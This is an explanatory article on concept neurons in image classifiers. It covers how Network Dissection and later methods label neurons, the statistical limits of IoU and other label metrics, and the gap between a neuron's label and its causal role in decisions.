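# Concept neurons in image classifiers: what they can and cannot guarantee about a model's decisions

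## What a concept neuron is, and what explaining a decision requires

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra", "ski resort" or "pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. A trained network consists of millions of numbers, and a reader can learn almost nothing from those numbers alone about why a photograph ended up in a given class. However, some components of the network reliably become active in response to a particular thing that people can name, such as airplanes, snow or beds. Researchers call such a component a concept neuron or concept detector. A concept here is any property that people can name and judge present or absent in an image or part of one.

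A concept neuron's activity is not enough to explain a classifier's decision. If a classifier labels a photograph "ski resort" while its snow neuron is active, the snow may have been the reason, but showing that it was requires several facts beyond the neuron's activity.

### From pixels to class scores

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a version of VGG-16, an older, relatively simple network, that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. These numbers pass through 13 convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones. A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights and adds up the products. Its output, called its activation, is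 this sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer keeps negative sums too and outputs one sum per class, called the class score. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score.

Training sets the network's weights by repeatedly measuring its errors on labelled images and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce them. Nobody assigns a concept to any neuron during training.

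In a convolutional layer, a neuron applies one small grid of weights at every position of the image. Its output is a map with one number per position, high where the pattern it detects appears and low elsewhere. Engineers call the neuron a channel and its output an activation map, while the literature on concepts mostly uses "neuron" or "unit" for the entire channel. The last convolutional layers of VGG-16 each have 512 channels, with maps of 14 by 14 positions. When researchers want a single number per image, they take the map's highest value or its average.

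In the standard account of these channels, as retold in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023), the early layers detect colours and textures, the middle layers combine these into fur, eyes and ears, and the last layers combine those into animals. The intermediate concepts are emergent, meaning that the network learns them in training without their being labelled. For example, the network of Bau and colleagues was trained only on scene labels, such as "airfield" and "hangar", yet one of its channels came to respond to airplanes.

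A concept can be spread across several neurons. The activations of a layer with *n* neurons are a list of *n* numbers, which define a point in a space with *n* axes. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the neurons, such as 0.6 times one activation plus 0.8 times another. One can compute this combination for any image and treat it like a single neuron. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe a common way to find a direction for a chosen concept. For stripes, one collects the layer's activations on images with and without stripes, fits a flat boundary between the two groups, and takes the direction perpendicular to it. Lee et al. warn that in probing, a closely related method, the fitted classifier may rely on a correlation in the activations that the network itself does not use.

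### Four claims about one neuron

Suppose a researcher runs a few thousand images (the probing set) through a classifier, finds a neuron that is highly active almost only where there are stripes, and labels it "stripes". The statement "this is the stripe neuron" can mean four different things.

It can mean that the neuron's activity correlates with the presence of stripes across the images tested. The probing set directly supports this claim of association.

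It can also mean that the label is correct over all inputs, including untested ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) states this requirement as activation on "all and only" the inputs that the label picks out. A neuron can be strongly associated with a label without meeting this requirement, because two properties can coincide in the probing set. Räz gives the example of a neuron that responds to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane. If the probing images contain no such tubes that aren't planes, and no planes that aren't such tubes, the neuron's activations on them can't show which of the two it responds to.

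A third meaning is that the classifier's output depends on the neuron, and here the subject has changed. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, make the change visible by cutting the network in two at the neuron's layer. Slightly simplified, they write the output for an image *x* as

f(x) = g(a(x), r(x)),

where a(x) is the activation of the neuron in question, r(x) stands for the activations of all the other neurons in its layer, and g is everything that comes after. A label describes the step from *x* to a(x). Dependence concerns the step from a(x) to the output, through g. Oikarinen and colleagues call these different problems, which may need different methods, and restrict their own framework to labels. The usual test for dependence is ablation: fix the neuron's activation, in most cases at zero, leave the rest of the network alone, and see how the output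 changes.

Finally, the sentence can mean that the output depends on the neuron *because* the neuron carries the concept of stripes. This is what people usually want from an explanation. Ablation alone cannot show it, since the neuron may affect the output through something other than the concept it is labelled with. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) makes this objection to intervention methods in general. It argues that they trace how internal states affect decisions, and so cannot determine whether a neuron truly encodes the intended concept.

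Huang and colleagues came closer to testing this last claim, though in the language model GPT-2 XL rather than an image classifier. They used prompts such as "The year after Y is", which the model completes correctly. While the model processed a prompt with one year, they replaced the activation of a supposed year neuron with its activation from a prompt with a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match. GPT-4 had generated the labels they tested, and these ranked in the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own scoring. But the neurons activated on only 64% of the test inputs that fitted their labels, and only half of the inputs that activated them fitted the labels. The swaps produced no evidence that the neurons passed the labelled concepts on to the output. A label can therefore score highly even when it describes the neuron's activations poorly and the model has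 not been shown to use the neuron for that concept.

### A zebra score with two stripe neurons

A made-up classifier shows how far the claims can come apart. Neurons A and B both output 1 if there are stripes in the image and 0 if there are none, without exception. Neuron H outputs 1 for the shape of a horse. The classifier computes

zebra score = 0·A + 3·B + 2·H.

A photograph of a zebra scores 5, one of a grey horse scores 2, and one of a striped shirt scores 3. Ablating A on the zebra photograph leaves the score at 5, while ablating B lowers it to 2.

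Neuron A detects stripes perfectly but explains nothing about the score, because its activation is multiplied by a weight of 0. Neuron B has the same activation as A on every possible image, but its weight is 3, so it affects the score. The neurons differ only in these weights, which are applied after they activate, so comparing their activations with labelled images cannot tell them apart, however many images are used.

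Suppose a neuron G that responds to dry grass replaces B and keeps its weight of 3. Suppose also that everything striped in the probing set is a zebra standing on dry grass, and that no other picture shows dry grass. G's activity then matches stripes perfectly, so the researcher labels it "stripes". Ablating G lowers the score of every zebra in the set by 3, which seems to confirm that the classifier relies on stripes. Testing the classifier on a zebra in a snowy zoo, which would score only 2, would reveal that it relies on grass instead.

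| Neuron | Activity goes with stripes in the probing set | Label "stripes" correct on all inputs | Zebra score depends on the neuron | Score depends on it because it carries stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| G | yes | no | yes | no |

In a real network, a neuron in a middle layer feeds many later neurons, so a zero weight in one sum does little to show that the output doesn't depend on it. To show that, one has to follow every path from the neuron to the output. Dependence also varies by class. Neuron A might have a weight of 4 in the score for "barber's pole", and it would then explain much of that score.

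### Two conditions for representing a concept, and the case for starting with meaning

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) turns similar distinctions into a definition in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. On this definition, a part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions. The first, coactivation, is that the part becomes active on instances of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. These conditions mirror what it takes for a person to have a concept, which is to know which things fall under it and to be able to do something with it. For example, a unit represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network without it fails at sums it could do before.

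Neuron A meets the coactivation condition but not the functional-role condition, and B meets both. G shows that the functional-role condition must be worded carefully. Ablating G changes the score on every image that contains stripes, so a hurried tester would pass it, but stripes had no role in the prediction for the ablation to remove. The coactivation condition, taken literally, is also too lenient, because a neuron that fired on every image would satisfy it. It should also require that the neuron not fire when the concept is absent.

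Freiesleben thinks that single neurons mostly fail to represent human concepts. The neurons reported so far often coactivate only weakly with their concepts, and removing them tends to do little harm. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that people do not use, but he doubts that they store the human ones in individual units. He says he would change his mind if he saw a network whose units coactivate with human concepts, and in which removing those units destroys the role of those concepts.

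Others hold that finding meaningful units already goes far towards explaining the network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that we can understand the weights between two neighbouring layers once we know what the neurons in each layer respond to. They describe a car neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 whose weights make it respond to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Knowing that the earlier neurons detect windows and wheels makes it clear how the car neuron detects cars. They also use evidence other than coactivation for what a neuron detects. One of their seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves is that later neurons that take input from them respond to circles, spirals and other things made of curves.

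Two years later, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. A reader can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Neurons are roughly the variables of a network, so understanding them is "arguably" the central task. Olah also acknowledges that a variable's meaning ultimately comes from how the program uses it.

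Given that concession, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Both need to know how the network uses a neuron as well as what the neuron means. They disagree about how often single neurons provide both, and about which to look for first. The zebra formula fits Olah's view, because anyone who knows what A, B and H respond to can read the explanation from the weights 0, 3 and 2. The labels were necessary for that, but would have been misleading without the weights. In a deep network, many layers may separate a neuron from the class scores. Many of the neurons in between are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, and Olah and colleagues themselves call polysemanticity a major obstacle to reading the weights.

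### Two things called faithfulness

Papers on this subject often promise "faithful" explanations, and they do not all promise the same thing.

In work on labelling neurons, the word applies to the label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether the concept found for a neuron captures the neuron's underlying function. They define this as the similarity between two functions of the image, the neuron's activation f(x) and the concept c(x), which gives the probability that the concept is present. One such similarity is the probability, over all images, that f(x) = c(x). The formula does not include the layers after the neuron, so even a perfect guarantee of this kind would cover A and B equally.

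Elsewhere, "faithful" describes an explanation of the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be either without being the other, and they consider it dangerous to conflate the two. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses the word in the same sense in medicine. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes faithfulness testable. The importance that an explanation assigns to each factor must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when one intervenes on the model, and the interventions must keep to states that the model's training covered. In the zebra example, setting B to 0 while A stays at 1 breaks the second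 requirement, because no image produces that combination. This does no harm in a plain sum, but the later layers of a deep network may respond to such a state in ways that are poor evidence of how they normally work.

"A responds to stripes" is thus a faithful label. The explanation "the classifier answered zebra because A responded to stripes" uses that label and is quite plausible, but it is unfaithful to how the classifier made the decision. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, find the same gap in a newer technique for language models. One network describes an activation in English, another reconstructs the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. They argue that a description can contain enough information to identify the activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

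The two kinds of error lead someone inspecting a medical classifier to opposite mistakes. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model whose pneumonia prediction is attributed to a neuron labeled "lung opacity", but the neuron actually responds to markings specific to a hospital. As with the grass neuron, the output does depend on the neuron but the label is wrong, so a doctor who trusts the label will mistake a hospital's markings for a medical finding.

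The opposite mistake is to find an attribute inside the model and conclude that the model uses it. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, a 2026 study, compared encoding with linear use for 24 patient attributes across six models. It measured encoding by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the attribute gets a higher score than one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Sex was the most strongly encoded attribute, at 0.942, but contributed almost nothing to the prediction of medical findings, with a mean drop below 0.001. Race (Black versus White) averaged 0.83 and contributed 0.0015. Sex in these models looks much like neuron A, although these figures describe information spread over a model's activations, not single neurons, and a measure of linear use could miss a more complicated dependence.

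Encoding can still be harmful. In 2024, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reported that disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images carry significant information about age, race and sex in their penultimate layers, and linked this encoding to unequal performance across groups of patients. Glocker, Jones and colleagues had written in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) that it was unclear how to establish whether a model actually uses such information. An inspector who finds a patient's sex encoded in the activations has good reason to ask whether the diagnosis depends on it, but needs a separate test to find out.

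## Matching neurons to concepts with labelled images

Researchers who want to know whether a classifier uses a concept neuron first have to find one and name its concept. They used to do this by eye, looking at the image patches that activated a neuron most and writing down what the patches had in common. That takes too long for a network with thousands of neurons. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) replaced the inspection with a calculation that uses hand-drawn annotations. Most later labelling methods either extend that calculation or avoid the need for the annotations.

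### How Network Dissection assigns a label

The method needs images labelled with the position of each concept. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to exact pixels, while scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

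For each neuron, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Pool the values from all positions in all images, and find the level that only the top 0.5% exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotated image, interpolating between the known positions.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches that level. These pixels are the neuron's mask for the image, M(x).
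5. Compare this mask with the annotated mask L(x) of every concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Across the images, the numerator counts the pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts those in at least one. If the neuron's mask covers 100 pixels, the concept's mask covers 300, and they share 80, the IoU is 80/320, or 25%. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 4%. If several concepts pass, they keep only the one with the highest IoU, which discards the evidence that the neuron also responds to the others. To compare networks, they count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector.

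A neuron can only receive a label that is in the collection. If it responds to something that Broden lacks, it will score poorly or get the nearest available label. People described one AlexNet neuron as detecting "horizontal lines", for example, while the procedure chose "crosswalk". (AlexNet is an early convolutional network, with five convolutional layers.)

Bau and colleagues also asked online raters to judge the labels. For each neuron, raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted, and answered whether a given phrase described most of the patches. People could make sense of 194 of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For these, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau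 and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, reports that raters accepted 75% of the object labels in the last layer but only 39% of the texture labels. Since raters saw only the strongest activations, these results don't show whether the labels also fit weaker ones.

### Rotating the neurons

A procedure that picks the best match from 1,197 concepts might find a label for almost anything. Earlier research had reported that random combinations of neurons were as interpretable as individual neurons, which would mean there is nothing special about a single neuron.

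Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by rotating the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes. A random rotation Q replaces the layer's 256 axes, one per neuron, with 256 new directions, each a weighted combination of all the neurons. With only two neurons, one for dogs and one for cars, a 45-degree rotation would give roughly 0.7·dog + 0.7·car and 0.7·car − 0.7·dog. Neither direction matches dogs or cars cleanly, but the rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it. If g is the rest of the network and r is the rotated activations, then g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the original output.

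The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both. They also retrained the layers above the rotation to see whether a network could learn from rotated activations. The retrained network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation.

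The rotated units went through the same search over the same concepts, so the size of the vocabulary can't explain most of the original labels. In these networks, single neurons line up with nameable concepts more often than arbitrary directions do. But the original and rotated networks classify every image identically, so a classifier can make the same decisions with far fewer concept neurons. Training details also affect the number of detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number in AlexNet but left its accuracy about the same (50.5% against 50.0%).

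### Unit 150 and the airplanes

In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied a revised procedure to the VGG-16 scene classifier, with the threshold set at the top 1% of activations. They used a segmentation model, a separate network that assigns concepts to pixels, instead of human annotations to mark 1,825 concepts in images held out from training. This makes a much larger vocabulary practical, but any mistakes the segmentation model makes affect the labels. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and some of these concepts matched several units.

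Unit 150 matched airplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%. Bau and colleagues then tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, two of which are airplanes ("airliner" and "warplane"). They counted an image as an airplane if the highest value in the unit's map exceeded 23.4. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplane images that exceeded the cut-off and the share of other images that did not. The result is good evidence that the unit is associated with airplanes, since the images came from a different collection than the one used to label it.

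It does not follow that an image probably shows an airplane when unit 150 is active. That depends on how common airplanes are. Assume that both error rates are 14.4%, which the balanced accuracy allows but does not establish, and that airplanes make up 0.2% of images, as they would if ImageNet's 1,000 classes were equally common. Of 100,000 images, 200 then show an airplane, and about 171 of these activate the unit. But 14.4% of the other 99,800 activate it too, which is about 14,371 images. The precision is

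171 / (171 + 14,371) ≈ 1.2%.

An image that activates unit 150 is about six times as likely to show an airplane as a randomly chosen image, but almost 99% of the images that activate it show no airplane.

Precision depends heavily on the assumption of equal error rates, and also on the mix of images. If the unit missed 28% of airplanes but responded to only 0.8% of other images, its balanced accuracy would still be 85.6%, but its precision would be about 15%. With equal error rates and a set in which half the photographs show airplanes, precision would be 85.6%. Readers told that a neuron "detects airplanes with 86% accuracy" can therefore infer little about what its activity means for a particular photograph, unless they also know both error rates and the frequency of airplanes.

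### How much overlap is enough

Freiesleben finds the numbers behind Network Dissection unimpressive. The best units shown in the 2017 study have an IoU of at most 30%, and the study does not justify its cut-off of 4%. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, while up to 37 of its units match "airplane". Bau and colleagues had reported that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That supports their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that a unit with an IoU of 5% is labelled correctly.

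The low values are partly a consequence of the method. Suppose a unit is active on a share *t* of all pixels and the concept covers a share *c*. Their overlap can't be larger than the smaller share, and their union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

IoU ≤ min(t, c) / max(t, c).

A unit that is active on 1% of pixels cannot have an IoU above 20% with a concept that covers 5%, even if it is never active anywhere else. With the 2017 threshold of 0.5%, the limit would be 10%. If airplanes cover only 0.2% of pixels, a unit that is active on 1% must be active mostly on other things, so its IoU with airplanes can't exceed 20% either.

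Quite different units can therefore have the same IoU. The table shows what an IoU of 9% would imply for a unit active on 1% of pixels.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Active pixels that lie on the concept | Concept pixels where the unit is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% | 17% | 17% |
| 5% | 20% | 50% | 10% |

A score of 9% is nearly half the maximum for a concept that covers 5% of pixels, but a weak match for one that covers 1%. A fixed cut-off of 4% is also stricter for some concepts than for others. At the 1% threshold, a concept that covers more than a quarter of all pixels can never reach the cut-off. A concept that covers 5% passes once 23% of the unit's active pixels lie on it, which is almost five times what chance would give but leaves most of the activity unexplained.

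So Freiesleben is right that the cut-off is arbitrary, but a low IoU alone does not show that the match is poor. Reporting the two shares in the last columns would be more informative. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports both for 512 neurons in ResNet18, a newer scene classifier, using labels that could combine up to three concepts. It divides each neuron's activations into five ranges. In the highest range, with human annotations, an average of 18% of the active pixels lay on the labelled concepts, the neurons were active on an average of 14% of the concepts' pixels, and the average IoU was 7%. These figures support the sceptics, because even a typical neuron's strongest activations fall mostly outside the label. In the lowest range, the average IoU rose to 22%, probably because weak activations cover much more of each image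 and large regions overlap easily, so a higher IoU does not necessarily mean that a neuron is more specific.

### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Neurons may match concepts poorly because a single word is too simple. In 2020, Mu and Andreas proposed compositional explanations, which label a neuron with a logical formula such as "(cat OR car) AND white". The score is still IoU, but the second mask is the set of pixels where the formula is true.

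There are too many formulas to try them all, so researchers usually use beam search. They score each concept on its own, keep the best few (often five), extend each with AND, OR or AND NOT plus another concept, and repeat up to a length of about three concepts. This can miss the best formula if its first part scores poorly alone. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found a way to rule out most formulas without scoring them, which made it feasible to find the guaranteed best one. Beam search had returned a different formula from the best one for 9% of the neurons in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161.

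However, the better formulas hardly improved the fit. Among the neurons for which the two searches disagreed, the average IoU rose from 7.3% to 7.7% in ResNet18, from 4.6% to 4.9% in AlexNet and from 3.9% to 4.1% in DenseNet161. Imperfect search is therefore not the main reason for the low scores. Longer formulas could raise the scores, but that would not show that the neurons match concepts. As La Rosa and Gilpin note, the achievable IoU would approach 100% with no limit on length, because a long enough list of exceptions can fit anything.

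A formula can also imply more than the images support. Beam search labelled one neuron "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The probing set contained no ball pit in a dining room, so it could not test that part of the label. The optimal formula, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", applies the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

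### Labels without hand-drawn masks

All of these methods require images in which the location of each concept is marked. La Rosa and Gilpin let users enter any list of concepts, which an open-vocabulary segmentation model then marks in the images. In the highest activation range, the resulting labels had an average IoU of 7.9%, slightly above the 7.0% for human annotations.

Other methods don't use the location of a concept within an image. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits a picture. CLIP-Dissect compares a neuron's activations across the probing images with CLIP's scores for each candidate word, and chooses the word whose scores follow the most similar pattern. This requires no annotation, but the label depends on CLIP's scores and on the list of candidate words.

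Free-text methods describe neurons without a fixed list of concepts. MILAN (2022) uses a captioning model trained on descriptions people wrote for neurons. Describe-and-Dissect (2025) uses one model to caption the image regions that most activate a neuron and a language model to summarise the captions. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) object that MILAN's descriptions are often too specific to capture a broad concept, and that Describe-and-Dissect's can be too vague, such as "various perched creatures".

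LINE searches for a neuron's concept by trial and error, starting with the 1,000 ImageNet class names. It ranks them by how strongly photographs of each class activate the neuron, then puts the five best names and five random ones in a list with their scores. A language model reads the list and proposes a new concept, such as "red fruit" after "strawberry" and "cherry". An image generator makes five pictures of the new concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more concept that summarises the top three, and LINE chooses the concept with the highest score. For one neuron, the search began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting".

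About a quarter of the winning labels were not in the initial vocabulary, which suggests how often a fixed list lacks the best available word. LINE also works on vision transformers, a newer type of network than the convolutional ones in the early studies. Across six combinations of network and training data, pictures of the concept LINE assigned to a neuron activated it more than control images did 95% of the time, compared with 84% for CLIP-Dissect and 76% for Describe-and-Dissect. When Zaigrajew and colleagues edited labelled objects out of some photographs, the activations fell.

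However, the score rewards only a strong response to the proposed concept. A neuron that responds strongly to weightlifting and almost as strongly to ten unrelated things would still get the label "weightlifting". The scoreboard would list any of the ten that the search proposed, but Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search may explore only one of a neuron's concepts. They also warn that the method may work poorly in fields such as medical imaging, where the language model and the image generator may not have learned the relevant concepts.

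### How often neurons are active without their concept

A group around Pascal Hitzler at Kansas State University has measured how often labelled neurons respond to images of other things. The group labels neurons by concept induction, which searches for a logical description that fits one set of examples and excludes another. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues first applied this method to neurons in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023), using a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.

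Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*. They studied a ResNet50V2 that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, and labelled the 64 neurons in the layer just before the output. Each neuron's positive examples are the images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and its negative examples are those that activate it to at most 20%. The program receives the names of the objects in each image, links them to the hierarchy and looks for the description with the highest coverage, which is the share of all examples that the description sorts correctly.

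High coverage is weak evidence that a label fits its neuron. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 99.9%, but none of 87 new pictures of these objects activated its neuron. This is probably because negative examples far outnumber positive ones. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a description that fits no image would have a coverage of 99%.

The group therefore tested every label on new pictures from Google Images, and counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron at all. Labels passed for 20 of the 50 neurons that were ever active. The group also tested labels from CLIP-Dissect, of which 8 passed, and from GPT-4, of which 27 passed. The table shows some of the results, with the share of pictures of the labelled concept that activated the neuron first, and then the share for pictures retrieved for that method's other labels.

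| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk: 89%, 29% | restaurants: 32%, 34% | street scene: 92%, 30% |
| 3 | night table: 90%, 57% | dresser: 95%, 66% | bedroom: 98%, 63% |
| 16 | mountain and bushes: 87%, 25% | bathroom: 2%, 32% | urban landscape: 74%, 28% |
| 43 | central reservation: 96%, 85% | highways: 100%, 62% | outdoor urban scene: 91%, 58% |

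For neuron 1, "crosswalk" and "street scene" did about equally well, so we can't tell from these pictures which is correct. "Street" is one of the ten classes the network has to recognise, which makes the broader label at least as plausible. Neuron 43 was active for 96% of the pictures of central reservations (the strips that divide a highway) but also for 85% of the others. It passed because the rule doesn't use the second figure.

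In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured the share of images without a neuron's concept that still activate the neuron. This share, which they call the error margin, falls quickly as the activation threshold rises. For neuron 43, it drops from 85% for any activation to 58% for activations above a fifth of the maximum, 20% above two fifths and 3% above three fifths. A stricter threshold also excludes some images that do show the concept, but the paper's main table reports that loss only for the loosest threshold.

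The margins also depend on the other images. The group repeated the measurement on 1,050 scene photographs from the ADE20K collection, and most margins were lower. But the crosswalk neuron's margin at two fifths of the maximum rose from 1.5% to 9.8%, perhaps because ADE20K has more streets without a crosswalk.

The error margin is the share of images without a concept that activate the neuron, not the share of activating images that lack the concept. For neuron 62, labelled "buffet", 12.4% of the Google pictures without a buffet activated it above a fifth of its maximum. The 2024 and 2026 papers both wrongly conclude that when the neuron is this active, detecting a buffet is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. If 10 of 1,000 images show a buffet and all 10 activate the neuron, about 123 of the other 990 do too, and 92% of the detections are wrong. On ADE20K, the error margin was higher,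 at 25.8%.

Requiring several neurons to be active at once reduces false positives. Neuron 22 was active for 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of other pictures. Four neurons that respond to skyscrapers were all active for 81% of skyscraper pictures and 13% of the others. If one image in a hundred showed a skyscraper, about 2% of the images that activated neuron 22 would show one, compared with about 6% of the images that activated all four neurons.

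## Testing whether a neuron's label is correct

The studies in the previous section judged labels by different measures, from pixel overlap to raters' opinions. A label can do well on one measure and badly on another, so researchers need to know which measures distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. Even with a good measure, they can test a label on only a limited set of images, and it may fail on others.

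### One neuron, four labels

Oikarinen and colleagues put these measures into a common framework called NeuronEval. It uses two lists, one recording how active the neuron is on each probing image and the other recording whether the concept is present. A metric is a formula that turns the two lists into a score. Evaluations also differ in which images they use, whether they compare entire images or single pixels, and who or what decides whether the concept is present. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted evaluations from 19 studies into this framework and compared 18 metrics.

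Their example has six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One neuron is active on the two dogs and the cat only, so the correct label is "pet". In the table, precision is the share of the images activating the neuron that contain the concept, and recall is the share of the images containing the concept that activate the neuron. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two names the other way round, because they treat the concept as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

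| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Of precision, recall and IoU, only IoU scores the correct label, "pet", above the alternatives. Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and recall can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow.

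Many published checks measure only precision or only recall. In 2017, Bau and colleagues showed raters the images that most activated a neuron and asked whether a label fit them, which measures something close to precision. Hitzler's group confirmed a label if at least 80% of new pictures of the concept activated the neuron, which measures recall. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applies the same rule to 64 neurons of an InceptionV3 network and confirms 32 labels. One of them is "snowy mountain", for a neuron that was active on 95% of pictures of snowy mountains but also on 53% of other pictures, so the label's precision would be low wherever snowy mountains are rare. For 29 of the 32 neurons, responses to the labelled concept were also statistically significantly stronger than responses to other pictures, but a significant difference may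 be far too small to make the label a good description.

### Why rare concepts defeat most metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two general tests. Both start from a neuron, the concept that describes it best, and a list of the images that contain this concept. The missing-labels test removes each image from the list with probability one half, to imitate a neuron label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random images until the list is about twice as long, to imitate a neuron label that is too broad. In the names of the tests, "labels" means the marks on the images. A usable metric should give the altered list a lower score than the original.

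They ran both tests on real units from image classifiers and language models, in eight settings, and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably, by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons on average. Five of the 18 passed:

- Correlation measures how closely the neuron's activation rises and falls with the presence of the concept.
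- Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the average from each list.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low.
- IoU is the overlap measure from Network Dissection, counted here over whole images instead of pixels.
- AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, as one varies how certain one must be that the concept is present.

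A made-up example shows how the other metrics fail. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images contain a concept, and a neuron is active on exactly those 10. A narrow label covers only 5 of them, and a broad label covers all 10 plus 10 other images. The correct label would score 100%, or 1, on every metric. The table lists the scores of the two wrong labels, followed by the share of real neurons whose score fell in each test.

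| Metric | Narrow label | Broad label | Fell in missing-labels test | Fell in extra-labels test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 50% | 100% | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 100% | 50% | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 99.95% | 99.90% | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.98% | 75% | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| AUROC | 99.98% | 75% | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| F1 | 67% | 67% | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 50% | 50% | 93.6% | 99.8% |
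| AUPRC | 50% | 50% | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Accuracy is the share of images on which neuron and concept agree. Here they agree on almost 10,000 images because the neuron is inactive and the concept absent, so five or ten errors barely lower the score. Balanced accuracy and AUROC drop for the broad label but hardly change for the narrow one, because the five images it wrongly leaves out are outnumbered by 9,995 others. F1 and IoU exclude the images where both are absent, so they fall by the same amount however rare the concept is.

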